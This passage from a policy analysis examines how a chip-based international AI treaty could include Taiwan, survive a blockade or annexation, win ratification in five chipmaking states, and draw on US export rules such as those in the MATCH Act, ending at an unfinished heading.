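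An even simpler option is for Taiwan to declare in writing that it will follow the treaty's chip rules and lodge the declaration with a third party, such as Switzerland or New Zealand. A unilateral promise can have legal force: the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests were binding. That ruling concerned a recognised state, however, so a disappointed chip buyer could argue that it does not cover Taiwan. The declaration should therefore state that Taiwan accepts binding arbitration, and Taiwanese law should repeat the promise.

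Commitments from companies avoid the question of Taiwan's status. TSMC could agree with the inspection agency to report each AI processor die it made and to refuse unregistered buyers. China already deals with TSMC as a business, and TSMC has a factory in Nanjing. But a company can't punish smugglers, and new management or a rival manufacturer might not keep to the terms. Such commitments would be useful in the months before Taiwan's law took effect, and for settling details such as how inspectors protect customers' designs.

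The separate protocol looks best if China would tolerate it, because it gives Taiwan enforceable rights. The fallback is the declaration, together with a monitoring condition in the main treaty. Either would give Taiwan firmer commitments than it now has under Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain declaration, which it has endorsed but not signed.

### Duties without equal rights

Critics can fairly object that most of these options would give Taiwan the heaviest duties but less standing than much less important participants. The objection is stronger against Scher and colleagues' draft, because China, which claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force, would sit on the Executive Council and help decide how many chips Taiwan could make.

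Chip limits might also make Taiwan less safe. Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a "silicon shield" because countries that need its chips have a reason to protect the island. The Stimson Center reports that American efforts to move chip production to the United States have already reduced Taiwanese trust in Washington. An agreement that capped production would further reduce the world's need for Taiwan's factories.

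Supporters can reply that Taiwan would have consented and could have refused. That is true, but the offer would come from the country Taiwan relies on for weapons, so refusing might have serious consequences. Supporters can also say that the Netherlands and South Korea would have no seat on the council either, but this reply is weaker because those states could gain a seat later, while Taiwan could not if membership were open only to states.

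The better answer is to write specific rights into the arrangement. Taiwan could have a vote on production caps and inspection rules for chip factories, access to arbitration, and a right to withdraw on the same notice as everyone else. It should also be able to refuse individual inspectors. The tuna convention entitles every member to have its nationals among the observers, and a similar provision here would let Chinese citizens into TSMC's most secret production lines. The IAEA's rules let a government object to a proposed inspector, and the nuclear agreement applies those rules to Taiwan. Taiwan would still lack a state's formal rank, but these rights would give it more say over chips than most states have. The objection would be a sound reason for Taipei to refuse an arrangement that lacked them.

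### Blockade or annexation

An entry-into-force condition that depends on Taiwan must also allow for a change in who controls the island. China could blockade it without landing troops. Taiwan's factories rely on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade would force many of them to stop within weeks or months. Taiwan's representative in Wellington or Bern could still hand over a signed document, but inspectors couldn't certify monitoring at factories they couldn't reach. China, or anyone else able to cut off the island, could therefore prevent the agreement from taking effect.

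A blockade would also reduce the need to track new AI chips, because far fewer would be made. The agreement should therefore let duties on existing chips begin without the monitoring in Taiwan. This exception should depend on a factual test, for example that inspectors have had no access to most of the listed factories for thirty days, rather than on a finding that a "blockade" or "war" exists, which Beijing could dispute. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), Beijing exploits ambiguities in international law about a blockade of Taiwan, and it could describe the operation as domestic customs enforcement.

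If China annexed Taiwan and the treaty credited output to whoever controlled the territory, China would acquire Taiwan's 90 per cent of leading-edge logic production, and with it Taiwan's power to block the agreement by refusing to join. The treaty should therefore give nobody credit for production in territory that changes hands by force after the text is adopted. The remaining participants could then meet the logic condition from their own output. They would cover only a tenth of former production, but few of the captured factories would run for long without Dutch parts, Japanese chemicals and American software.

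If China took control of Taiwan after the agreement was in force, the agreement would continue without Taiwan unless its terms provided otherwise. If China was a party, it would argue that its duties now covered the island. The other members should agree, because China would then have to admit inspectors to TSMC's factories. If China was not a party, the factories would fall outside the agreement, and members' duty to withhold equipment, parts and software from non-parties should apply to them immediately.

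A negotiated union with China could leave more of the arrangement intact. Hong Kong joined the GATT in 1986 with British sponsorship and has remained a separate WTO member since China took over in 1997. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* distinguishes this route from that of Taiwan, which applied on its own behalf. Taiwan might keep its own seat in an AI agreement if it came under Chinese sovereignty, as Hong Kong did in the WTO. But a separate seat would not guarantee independent control of the factories. The agency should therefore have to certify its access again after any change of government, whether by union or conquest, and members should suspend sales of chipmaking equipment to the island until it has done so.

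## Ratification politics in the chipmaking states

Even if China tolerated an arrangement with Taiwan, Taiwan's legislature could vote it down, and so could the legislatures of the other chipmaking states. No government has asked any of the five legislatures to approve a treaty that limits AI through chips, so the judgements here about how they would vote are inferences from each state's constitution, party strengths, industries and past treaties.

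### Negotiating with a legislature in the background

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. A government bargains with other governments at one table, and at the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home who must accept the result. A country's *win-set* is the range of agreements that would get enough votes at home. Legislators can only accept or reject the text, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other governments. Governments can therefore conclude an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

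A small win-set, the range of terms a state's legislature would ratify, makes agreement less likely but can improve the terms for that state. Suppose the other members would pay the Netherlands up to €10 billion a year for ASML's lost sales. If the Dutch parliament would approve the treaty for €2 billion, any amount from €2 billion to €10 billion is possible, and splitting the difference gives €6 billion. If parliament insists on at least €7 billion, the midpoint rises by €2.5 billion to €8.5 billion. If it insists on €11 billion, there is no deal, because the other members would not pay that much.

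American negotiators used the need for Senate approval as leverage in the 1970s, when the secretary of state warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. The tactic works best for a state whose ratification is required, because the agreement can't take effect without it.

Governments can exaggerate how much domestic politics constrains them. Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a government makes a promise in good faith and then cannot get the votes. He warns that a government that has changed its mind may claim to be in the same position. Other members of an AI agreement would find it hard to tell the difference, because a cabinet that wants a treaty to fail can give the ratification bill low priority.

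With five required parties, the text has to be one that all five can ratify domestically. A larger production quota for Korean memory chips might win support in Seoul but lose votes in Washington.

Foreign pressure can also enlarge a state's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany, Japan and the United States each promised an economic policy that part of its own government already wanted but could not get through. Putnam argues that neither the foreign demand nor the domestic faction would have been enough alone. An AI agreement's prospects therefore depend partly on whether each chipmaking state has a serious domestic group in favour of limits. Chip companies are the most likely organised opponents.

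### What the chip industry stands to lose

How hard the companies fight would depend mainly on whether the treaty caps the production of AI chips or only tracks them.

TSMC had sales of about NT$3.8 trillion ($122 billion) in 2025, equal to roughly 14 per cent of Taiwan's economic output, though sales overstate the value a company adds. It accounts for more than 40 per cent of the value of Taiwan's stock market, so a fall in its shares would hurt millions of savers. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. If a cap had halved that business and TSMC had found no other use for the capacity, it would have lost about 9 per cent of its revenue. The loss would be larger now because AI sales have grown faster than its other sales, but makers of phone and computer chips would take up some of the free capacity.

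South Korea's exposure to a cap goes beyond its HBM sales. Samsung and SK hynix together would sell about $65 billion of HBM a year at the rate Bernstein estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Both companies could move production lines from HBM to ordinary memory, but a cap would also lower the price of ordinary memory, which has become so expensive partly because AI data centres buy so much of it. Chips made up about 24 per cent of South Korea's exports in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices.

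The Korean companies also own large factories in China. Analysts estimate that Samsung makes about 40 per cent of its flash memory, the kind used for storage, in Xi'an, and that SK hynix makes about 40 per cent of its ordinary working memory in Wuxi. If China stayed out, a treaty that banned equipment sales to non-parties would stop these plants from modernising, and Beijing could retaliate against them. The plants would be much safer if China joined.

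Equipment makers worry most about their sales in China. About €8 billion of ASML's machine sales in 2025, a third of the total, went there. Tokyo Electron earned around ¥1 trillion in China in the year to March 2025, about two fifths of its sales. In *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*, Teece and Linden cite a survey of a hundred companies important to Japan's economic security. Most saw China as a significant risk in the medium to long term, yet none planned to reduce the share of its sales made there. Teece and Linden argue that allies won't sustain export controls that are only a cost to their companies, and they recommend opening other markets in return.

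A treaty that only tracked chips would cost these companies much less, and some would gain. If China joined and accepted inspections, governments would have less reason to keep their export controls, and ASML, Tokyo Electron and NVIDIA might recover Chinese sales. A cap would also help phone and computer makers, which would pay less for memory, and cloud companies, whose existing AI chips would become scarcer.

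| Industry | Treaty that only tracks AI chips | Treaty that caps AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Small cost, possible gain in China | Fewer new machines, but servicing continues |
| Japanese equipment and materials | Small cost, possible gain in China | Large loss on machines, smaller loss on photoresist |
| Korean memory | Reporting costs, safer plants in China if it joins | Lower HBM sales and lower prices for other memory |
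| Taiwanese chipmaking | Inspectors close to trade secrets | Loss of its fastest-growing business |
| American chip design and AI | Reporting costs, possible gain in China | The largest loss, since NVIDIA earns about nine tenths of its revenue from data centres |

### The Netherlands and the European Union

Under Article 91 of the Dutch Constitution, a treaty cannot bind the kingdom until parliament has approved it. Parliament approves a treaty tacitly if thirty days pass without either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either, asking for a bill. According to the Netherlands' *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), a government reply to a Council of Europe questionnaire, ministers don't use this procedure if a treaty needs implementing legislation or if they expect a debate. A chip treaty would involve both, so the two chambers would have to pass an Act to approve it.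 If part of the treaty conflicted with the Constitution, the Act would need two thirds of the votes cast. Opponents might argue that limits on publishing AI research create such a conflict.

The government is badly placed to win such votes. Prime Minister Rob Jetten's coalition of the centrist D66, the right-wing liberal VVD and the Christian Democrat CDA has 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house. DutchNews.nl's *Rob Jetten's cabinet will be running into headwinds from day one* (2026) reports that it has 22 of the 75 seats in the Senate. It is therefore ten votes short of a majority in the lower house and sixteen short in the Senate. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Distribution of seats Plenary Hall* (2026) lists 20 seats for the left-wing PRO, which could supply the missing lower-house votes on its own, and nine for the right-wing JA21, whose support would leave the government one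 vote short.

The coalition parties can't count on one another either. In November 2026 the VVD voted against its own cabinet's tax plan, which passed with the minimum of 76 votes. *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the VVD's leader called the minority cabinet a "failed experiment" and that the parties needed four days of talks to stay together. A party willing to break with its own cabinet over a wealth tax might well do so over ASML. In 2024 an earlier cabinet promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven after ASML hinted that it might expand abroad. The Dutch government is also in a dispute with Washington over the MATCH Act, an American bill on allied sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and some members might see a chip treaty as another form of the same demand.

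The best precedent is the association agreement between the European Union and Ukraine. Both chambers of the Dutch parliament approved it in 2015, but in April 2016, 61 per cent of voters rejected it in an advisory referendum with a turnout of 32 per cent. The other 27 member states all ratified, which left the Netherlands as the last required party. Prime Minister Mark Rutte then obtained written assurances from the other leaders that the agreement was not a step towards EU membership and gave Ukraine neither a collective security guarantee nor extra money, according to Fox News' *EU Ukraine pact clears major hurdle with Dutch approval*. The Senate approved the agreement on 30 May 2017, though three of the CDA's twelve senators voted against it, according to the Dutch Senate's *Senate approves Association Agreement EU-Ukraine* (2017).

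After the negotiations were over, Dutch voters narrowed the range of agreements their government could ratify, and Rutte won a concession as a result. The concession was easy to grant because it clarified how to read the text without changing it. A promise to compensate ASML would cost more.

Voters could not repeat this today, because parliament abolished advisory referendums in 2018. A constitutional amendment to introduce binding referendums passed the lower house in January 2025. Breunese, Koole and colleagues (2026) report that it has stalled in the Senate because its sponsor left parliament after the October 2025 election and nobody had taken it over by May 2026.

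The European Union adds another stage. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, but each member state is solely responsible for its national security, and a chip treaty would involve both. One solution is a *mixed agreement*, which the EU and all its member states ratify separately. The Ukraine agreement took this form, as did the trade agreement the EU signed with Canada in 2016. The Dutch Senate approved the Canadian agreement only in July 2022, by 40 votes to 35, although most of it had applied provisionally since 2017. If an AI agreement required every EU country to ratify, any of the 27 could block it, even though the treaty needed only one of them.

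The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows how to avoid this. It is open only to states, so the EU could not join, but it covers matters on which member states may no longer make treaties alone. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, therefore obtained the European Parliament's consent and then authorised member states to ratify (Council of the EU, *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2014). The authorisation came eleven months after the treaty's adoption. An AI agreement could likewise be open only to states and, among EU members, require only the Netherlands to ratify before it takes effect.

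By contrast, the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention alone, because the convention overlaps so heavily with the EU's own AI Act that member states had no power left to exercise. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the process took twenty months from signature. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), any later AI agreement will need its own assessment of who has the power to join. That assessment could take lawyers in Brussels and The Hague months, so it would be sensible to start before the agreement's text is final.

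In exceptional and compelling circumstances, Dutch law also lets the government accept a treaty before parliament has approved it, as long as the treaty does not conflict with the Constitution. The government must reserve the right to leave if parliament then refuses (BIICL and CIL, *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands*, 2012). This acceptance could complete the conditions for entry into force within weeks, and a later Dutch refusal would not end the treaty for the other states. The drafters should state whether such a conditional acceptance counts toward entry into force.

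A treaty needs no parliamentary approval if it lasts no more than a year and creates no substantial financial obligations. A one-year arrangement for inspectors to record ASML's deliveries might qualify, though the state would still have to respect EU law.

### Japan

Japan has the fastest procedure of the five. The cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Under the Constitution, the lower house's decision stands if the upper house rejects a treaty and the two houses cannot agree, or if the upper house does not act within thirty days. In the February 2026 election, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) under Sanae Takaichi won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats, enough to approve a treaty without opposition votes.

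The rule does not cover the laws needed to carry a treaty out. To override the upper house on those laws, the lower house needs two thirds of the votes, or 310 if everyone is present. The governing parties lacked an upper-house majority after the election, and the LDP has only six seats more than 310, so a few rebels could matter. Much of what a chip treaty requires would not need a new law, because ministers can already change the list of goods that need an export licence. They did so in July 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

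Japan's revised security treaty with the United States shows that this procedure can overcome strong opposition but can also damage the government that uses it. In May 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had police remove opposition members who were blocking the lower house, and his party approved the treaty that night. The upper house never voted, so the treaty received the Diet's approval automatically thirty days later, while huge crowds protested outside. Kishi resigned within weeks, but the treaty is still in force.

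In Japan, resistance to an AI treaty is more likely to come from inside the LDP and the economy ministry than from mass street protests. The government has put large subsidies into Rapidus, a company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, and a production cap could stop the company from running its new factory at full capacity. Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes the technology and contains no penalties. LDP members who distrust Beijing would also object to the Executive Council in MIRI's draft, which would give a seat to China but not to Japan. The obvious requests for Japan to make are a council seat or a guaranteed production quota for Rapidus.

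### South Korea

The South Korean Constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds of treaty, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose a heavy financial burden or need new legislation. A chip treaty would fall under at least one of these. The Assembly has a single chamber, which can consent by simple majority if at least half its members are present. The Democratic Party of President Lee Jae-myung and its satellite party won 175 of the 300 seats in April 2024, and the next general election is not due until 2028. If the president wanted the treaty, the opposition could slow it in committee but probably not defeat it.

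South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States shows how one country may delay ratification while it waits for another. The two governments signed it in June 2007, and the US government then asked for better terms on cars, which it got in December 2010. South Korea's National Assembly approved the agreement only in November 2011, a month after the US Congress. The governing party called a surprise session, an opposition member let off tear gas in the chamber, and the vote was 151 to 7. The governing party had held a majority since 2008, so a lack of votes was not the main reason for the delay. Korean leaders had little to gain from a political fight over a text that Congress might still reject, and they would face the same choice with an AI treaty.

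Governments in Seoul also try to avoid submitting agreements to the Assembly. In 2025 Lee's government treated its $350 billion investment deal with the United States as a memorandum that didn't need the Assembly's consent, and the opposition objected. The deal still needed a law to set up the funding, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs because the Assembly had not passed one. An administrative arrangement for inspectors could be delayed in the same way if it needed money or legal powers.

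In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. President Lee wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and NVIDIA agreed in October 2025 to supply it with more than 260,000 processors. South Korea's safety rules for the largest models apply above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. A tracking treaty looks acceptable to the Assembly. A treaty with a cap would conflict with the president's AI policy and bring Samsung and SK hynix, which have influence in both parties, into the debate.

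### The United States

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate that sits until January 2027 began with 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who caucus with the Democrats. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so any treaty needs substantial support from both.

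The Senate vote on the test ban treaty in October 1999 shows that a treaty can fail even when its cause is popular. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate two years earlier, but Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it. Democrats demanded a vote. Republican leaders, who knew they could defeat the treaty, suddenly agreed to hold one within days. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few opponents would not allow it. The treaty got 48 votes, with 51 against and one senator voting "present", which left it 19 short of the 67 it needed. Clinton had not secured enough votes in advance, and opponents controlled the timetable.

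*The ratification premium* argues that presidents whom senators regard as soft on rivals can overcome this handicap by making deals with other members of the political elite. President Obama did something like this in 2010, when he promised more money for nuclear weapons facilities while seeking votes for an arms treaty with Russia, which the Senate then approved by 71 to 26. For an AI treaty, a president might have to offer money for military AI or a tougher policy on Chinese chipmaking. A president with a reputation for toughness towards China would probably have to offer less.

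The president can avoid the two-thirds rule in two ways. In a *congressional-executive agreement*, both houses approve the text by ordinary majority, as they did for the WTO agreement in 1994. In practice, this usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end debate, unless Congress has passed a law to speed up the vote. The president can also accept an agreement alone, as Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Other countries would regard either as consent to be bound, so either would normally count toward the agreement's entry into force.

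An agreement that rests on the president alone is quick to make but easy to undo. The United States left the Paris Agreement under President Trump, rejoined under President Biden and left again in Trump's second term. China and the Dutch parliament would have good reason to doubt a chip agreement made the same way. The president would also need a statute to make American companies move their chips into monitored sites, so Congress would eventually have to act.

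American voters favour limits on AI more than South Korean voters do. In the same Pew survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and no other country had a higher share. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe, or never. But these questions did not mention China, inspectors or the loss of American chip sales, and support usually falls when a question mentions a policy's drawbacks.

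The parties are divided internally. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so few senators in either party wanted the industry entirely unregulated. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have jointly proposed compulsory testing of advanced AI. But in September 2025 the Trump administration told the United Nations that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Senators who distrust Beijing and senators who oppose regulation could easily form a bloc of 34 against a treaty with China, even without lobbying by NVIDIA.

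### Taiwan

Taiwan's single-chamber parliament, the Legislative Yuan, approves treaties by simple majority. Under a 2015 law, an agreement counts as a treaty and needs parliament's approval, whatever its title, if it affects people's rights and duties, concerns a major national interest such as defence or the economy, or requires a change to existing law. An inspection arrangement for TSMC would meet all three tests. It would need a vote even if an unofficial office signed it instead of a foreign ministry.

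President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party won only 51 of the 113 seats in Taiwan's legislature in January 2024. The Kuomintang has 52, the Taiwan People's Party has eight, and two independents usually vote with the Kuomintang. Voters rejected every attempt to recall Kuomintang legislators in the summer of 2025, and the next election is due in January 2028. The opposition has used its majority freely. In December 2025, for example, it kept the government's special defence budget off the agenda, although Washington supported it.

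Even a legislative majority may not be enough to ratify an agreement. In June 2013, Taiwan's Kuomintang government signed an agreement with China to open up trade in services. The following March, the chairman of a legislative committee declared its review complete within about half a minute. Students broke into the chamber and occupied it for more than three weeks. The Kuomintang had the votes to pass the agreement but never did, and lost power in 2016.

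The Kuomintang favours better relations with Beijing and might welcome an AI treaty that China accepted. Lai's party would find it easier to support one that the United States had asked for, and much harder to defend one that gave China influence over TSMC's output. A treaty written to satisfy both Washington and Beijing could therefore get votes from both parties, or give each a reason to attack it. Most legislators in either party would resist a production cap because of TSMC's size and the popular belief in a silicon shield. A tracking treaty with firm guarantees for trade secrets has a better chance.

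### Likely speed and main obstacles

The Council of Europe's AI convention places no requirements on chipmakers, yet the United States and Japan had not ratified it by October 2026, and South Korea had not signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A government that feared an imminent disaster would move faster. The times in the table are rough estimates for a treaty that only tracks chips and that each government supports. A cap on production would take longer to ratify in all five states and might fail in any of them.

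| State | Approval needed | Likely time after signature | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Majority in the lower house | 3–9 months | Subsidised chipmakers and distrust of China within the LDP |
| South Korea | Majority in the National Assembly | 6–12 months | Memory companies, and reluctance to vote before Washington |
| Netherlands | Act passed by both chambers, with EU authorisation | 12–24 months, or weeks under the emergency procedure if the EU agrees | Minority government and divided powers within the EU |
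| Taiwan | Majority in the Legislative Yuan | 6–24 months, possibly not before the 2028 election | A hostile majority and fear of losing control over TSMC |
| United States | Two thirds of senators present | 1–3 years, if at all; days or weeks if the president acts alone | 34 senators can block |

The agreement can take effect only when the last required party ratifies, and on these estimates that would be the United States. It would have to ratify as an AI developer even if the clause named no suppliers, so removing Japan or South Korea from the list would save little time. Removing the Netherlands or Taiwan would help only if the United States ratified unusually fast. The supplier states' legislatures could vote while the Senate was debating, with their ratifications to take effect only once the United States and China had also ratified. Opponents in Washington could then no longer argue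 that the allies would never follow.

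## US export rules as a substitute for allied ratification

A Dutch or Taiwanese vote on a chip agreement could take two years, so American negotiators might ask whether they need one. US export rules already cover many goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories. If the US government can stop TSMC, SK hynix and ASML from supplying a buyer, the United States is the only chipmaking state that has to ratify. The others could no longer block the agreement by refusing to ratify, and nobody would have to pay them to join.

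To substitute for allied ratification, US export rules would have to cover the relevant goods, remain effective when the host government objects, last as long as the agreement, and implement the duties it gives to suppliers. The case for them is strongest on the first condition.

### How the rules reach foreign goods

The US Commerce Department's export regulations apply to anything leaving the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. Two further rules extend them to foreign-made products.

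Under the *de minimis rule*, a foreign product comes under US export rules if the value of its controlled American parts exceeds a set share of the product's price. A part is controlled if it would need a licence when shipped to the same destination on its own. The limit is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for embargoed countries such as Iran. For a few sensitive products it is zero, so a single controlled part is enough.

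The *foreign direct product rule* depends on how a product was made, so it can apply to a product with no American parts. The regulations contain several versions, each with two conditions. First, the maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. Second, the product must be going to a listed country, company or use. Nearly every advanced chip factory has machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition.

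Coverage means that the exporter may need a licence, which American officials can grant or refuse. Foreign companies comply because the Commerce Department can fine them or cut them off from American goods. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei millions of disk drives made outside the United States.

### One Dutch machine

Suppose ASML builds a DUV lithography machine in Veldhoven and sells it to a Chinese chip factory for €60 million, of which €9 million pays for controlled American parts such as the light source. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the rules in force since December 2024.

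1. Content: €9 million is 15 per cent of the price, below the 25 per cent limit, so the ordinary content rule does not apply. If Washington set the limit for this model at zero, it would.
2. Direct product: European engineers designed most of the machine, but the 2024 wording also covers equipment containing a chip from a factory that uses American tools. A lithography machine is full of chips, so it qualifies.
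3. Destination: the buyer is in China, which the rule lists for this type of equipment.
4. Exemption: the rule exempts equipment shipped from the Netherlands, so ASML needs a Dutch licence but not an American one.

The Dutch government makes the final decision only because American officials wrote the exemption. ASML could not easily avoid US export rules by redesigning the machine. Replacing every American part would take the machine outside the content rule, but to avoid US rules entirely, ASML would also need chips made in factories without American tools.

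### From Huawei to high-bandwidth memory

The United States first used the direct product rule against a major chip buyer in May 2020, when it applied the rule to chips that Huawei had designed. In August it extended the rule to almost any chip sold to Huawei. TSMC, which had earned about 14 per cent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, stopped shipping to the company in mid-September. Taiwan's legislature never voted on the restrictions, and its government did not require its own licences for sales to Huawei until 2025.

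TSMC's compliance with the 2020 US rule restricting chip sales to Huawei is the best evidence that American rules can replace a foreign ratification. But complying cost TSMC little, because other customers took over Huawei's capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by about 25 per cent that year. A company that expected to lose a quarter of its sales permanently might look harder for a way around the rule.

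In October 2022 Washington applied the same approach to advanced AI chips bound for anywhere in China. It also restricted American chipmaking tools and barred American citizens from helping China's advanced factories, but the rules did not cover Dutch and Japanese machines. American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals would take their sales. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's controls took effect that July, and in September the Netherlands began licensing ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by projecting the pattern through a film of water.

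The Dutch controls left out two of ASML's older immersion lithography machines. In October 2023 Washington set the limit on US content in these machines at zero for shipments to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed a US licence to send them there. A year later the Dutch government required its own licences for the machines, and ASML no longer had to apply to Washington. So American pressure produced allied controls, but ministers introduced them by regulation and no parliament had to approve a treaty.

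The US export rules of December 2024 exempted chipmaking tools from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. They also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and gave no exemption to South Korea, the main supplier. The rules are therefore a major cause of the HBM shortage that now limits Huawei's output.

### The MATCH Act

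The Netherlands still lets ASML sell many DUV machines to China under licence and service those already there. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would end most of this trade.

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would require American officials to open talks with allied suppliers immediately and to list the equipment and Chinese factories concerned within 60 days. By day 150, officials would have to certify that every allied country making such equipment had matched the American restrictions, or name the countries that had not. They would then have to extend US controls to equipment from those countries and refuse licences for it. A single waiver could add up to 90 days only if allies were already taking concrete steps, so no ally could delay the controls for more than 240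 days.

A required party could keep a treaty from taking effect by doing nothing, but under the MATCH Act, an ally's inaction would bring its own companies under American rules.

The House text covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of precision. It also covers servicing at the listed factories, including remote software updates and staff training. A single controlled American part would bring a machine under US rules, and so would any chip inside it, because the bill presumes that chips come from American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that the bill restricts five Chinese companies by statute. Existing plants in China with non-Chinese owners, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

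Supporters make a security argument and a commercial one. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), from an advocacy group, endorses the bill because it would close the gap between American and allied controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from a think tank, describes the commercial disadvantage to American companies when China can buy from foreign suppliers what American companies may not sell it.

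European officials deny there is a gap. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the bloc's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He and the bill's supporters are partly talking about different things, since he was denying that goods slip past European controls and they object to sales that those controls allow.

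Restricting servicing matters more than restricting new sales in the short term. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A ban only on new machines would therefore have little effect on those two companies until about 2029.

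The cost to ASML is uncertain. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned of a 14 to 15 per cent fall in revenue, which IO+ attributes to a servicing ban alone. A servicing ban is very unlikely to account for the whole fall, because 14 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue is about €4.6 billion, more than half of what it earned that year from servicing and upgrades worldwide. Dassen's estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

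Dassen has also said that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an interest in making this argument, but outside analysts expect the existing chip controls to have a similar effect.

### The Dutch and European response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, the latest vote recorded in AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The act's best chance now lies in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A measure in that bill can become law without a separate vote, and a president can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. The House approved its version of the 2027 defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included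 in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act's link to the defence bill had made its early adoption much more likely. The government's main priority was to have the act removed from the defence bill, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that Sjoerdsma said in the same debate that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Ten members of parliament then proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's reach over foreign companies.

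The Dutch government objects mainly to the US making export decisions for it. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. The ministry prefers to judge sales case by case and does not oppose export controls as such.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Šefčovič told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own interest in the dispute, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

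The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would send a letter too. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the rules and agreements already in place. Congress had not yet made a final decision.

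Europe has legal means of responding to US export rules beyond writing letters. A 1996 law lets the EU forbid European companies from complying with listed foreign measures, and since 2023 the EU has been able to impose tariffs and other restrictions on a country that uses trade to coerce a member state. The 1996 law has a poor record. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU told its companies not to comply, but most large ones left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

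China has prepared for the same conflict. On 7 April 2026 its cabinet issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. Beijing could use them to penalise ASML if it stopped servicing machines on American orders.

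### When the host government says no

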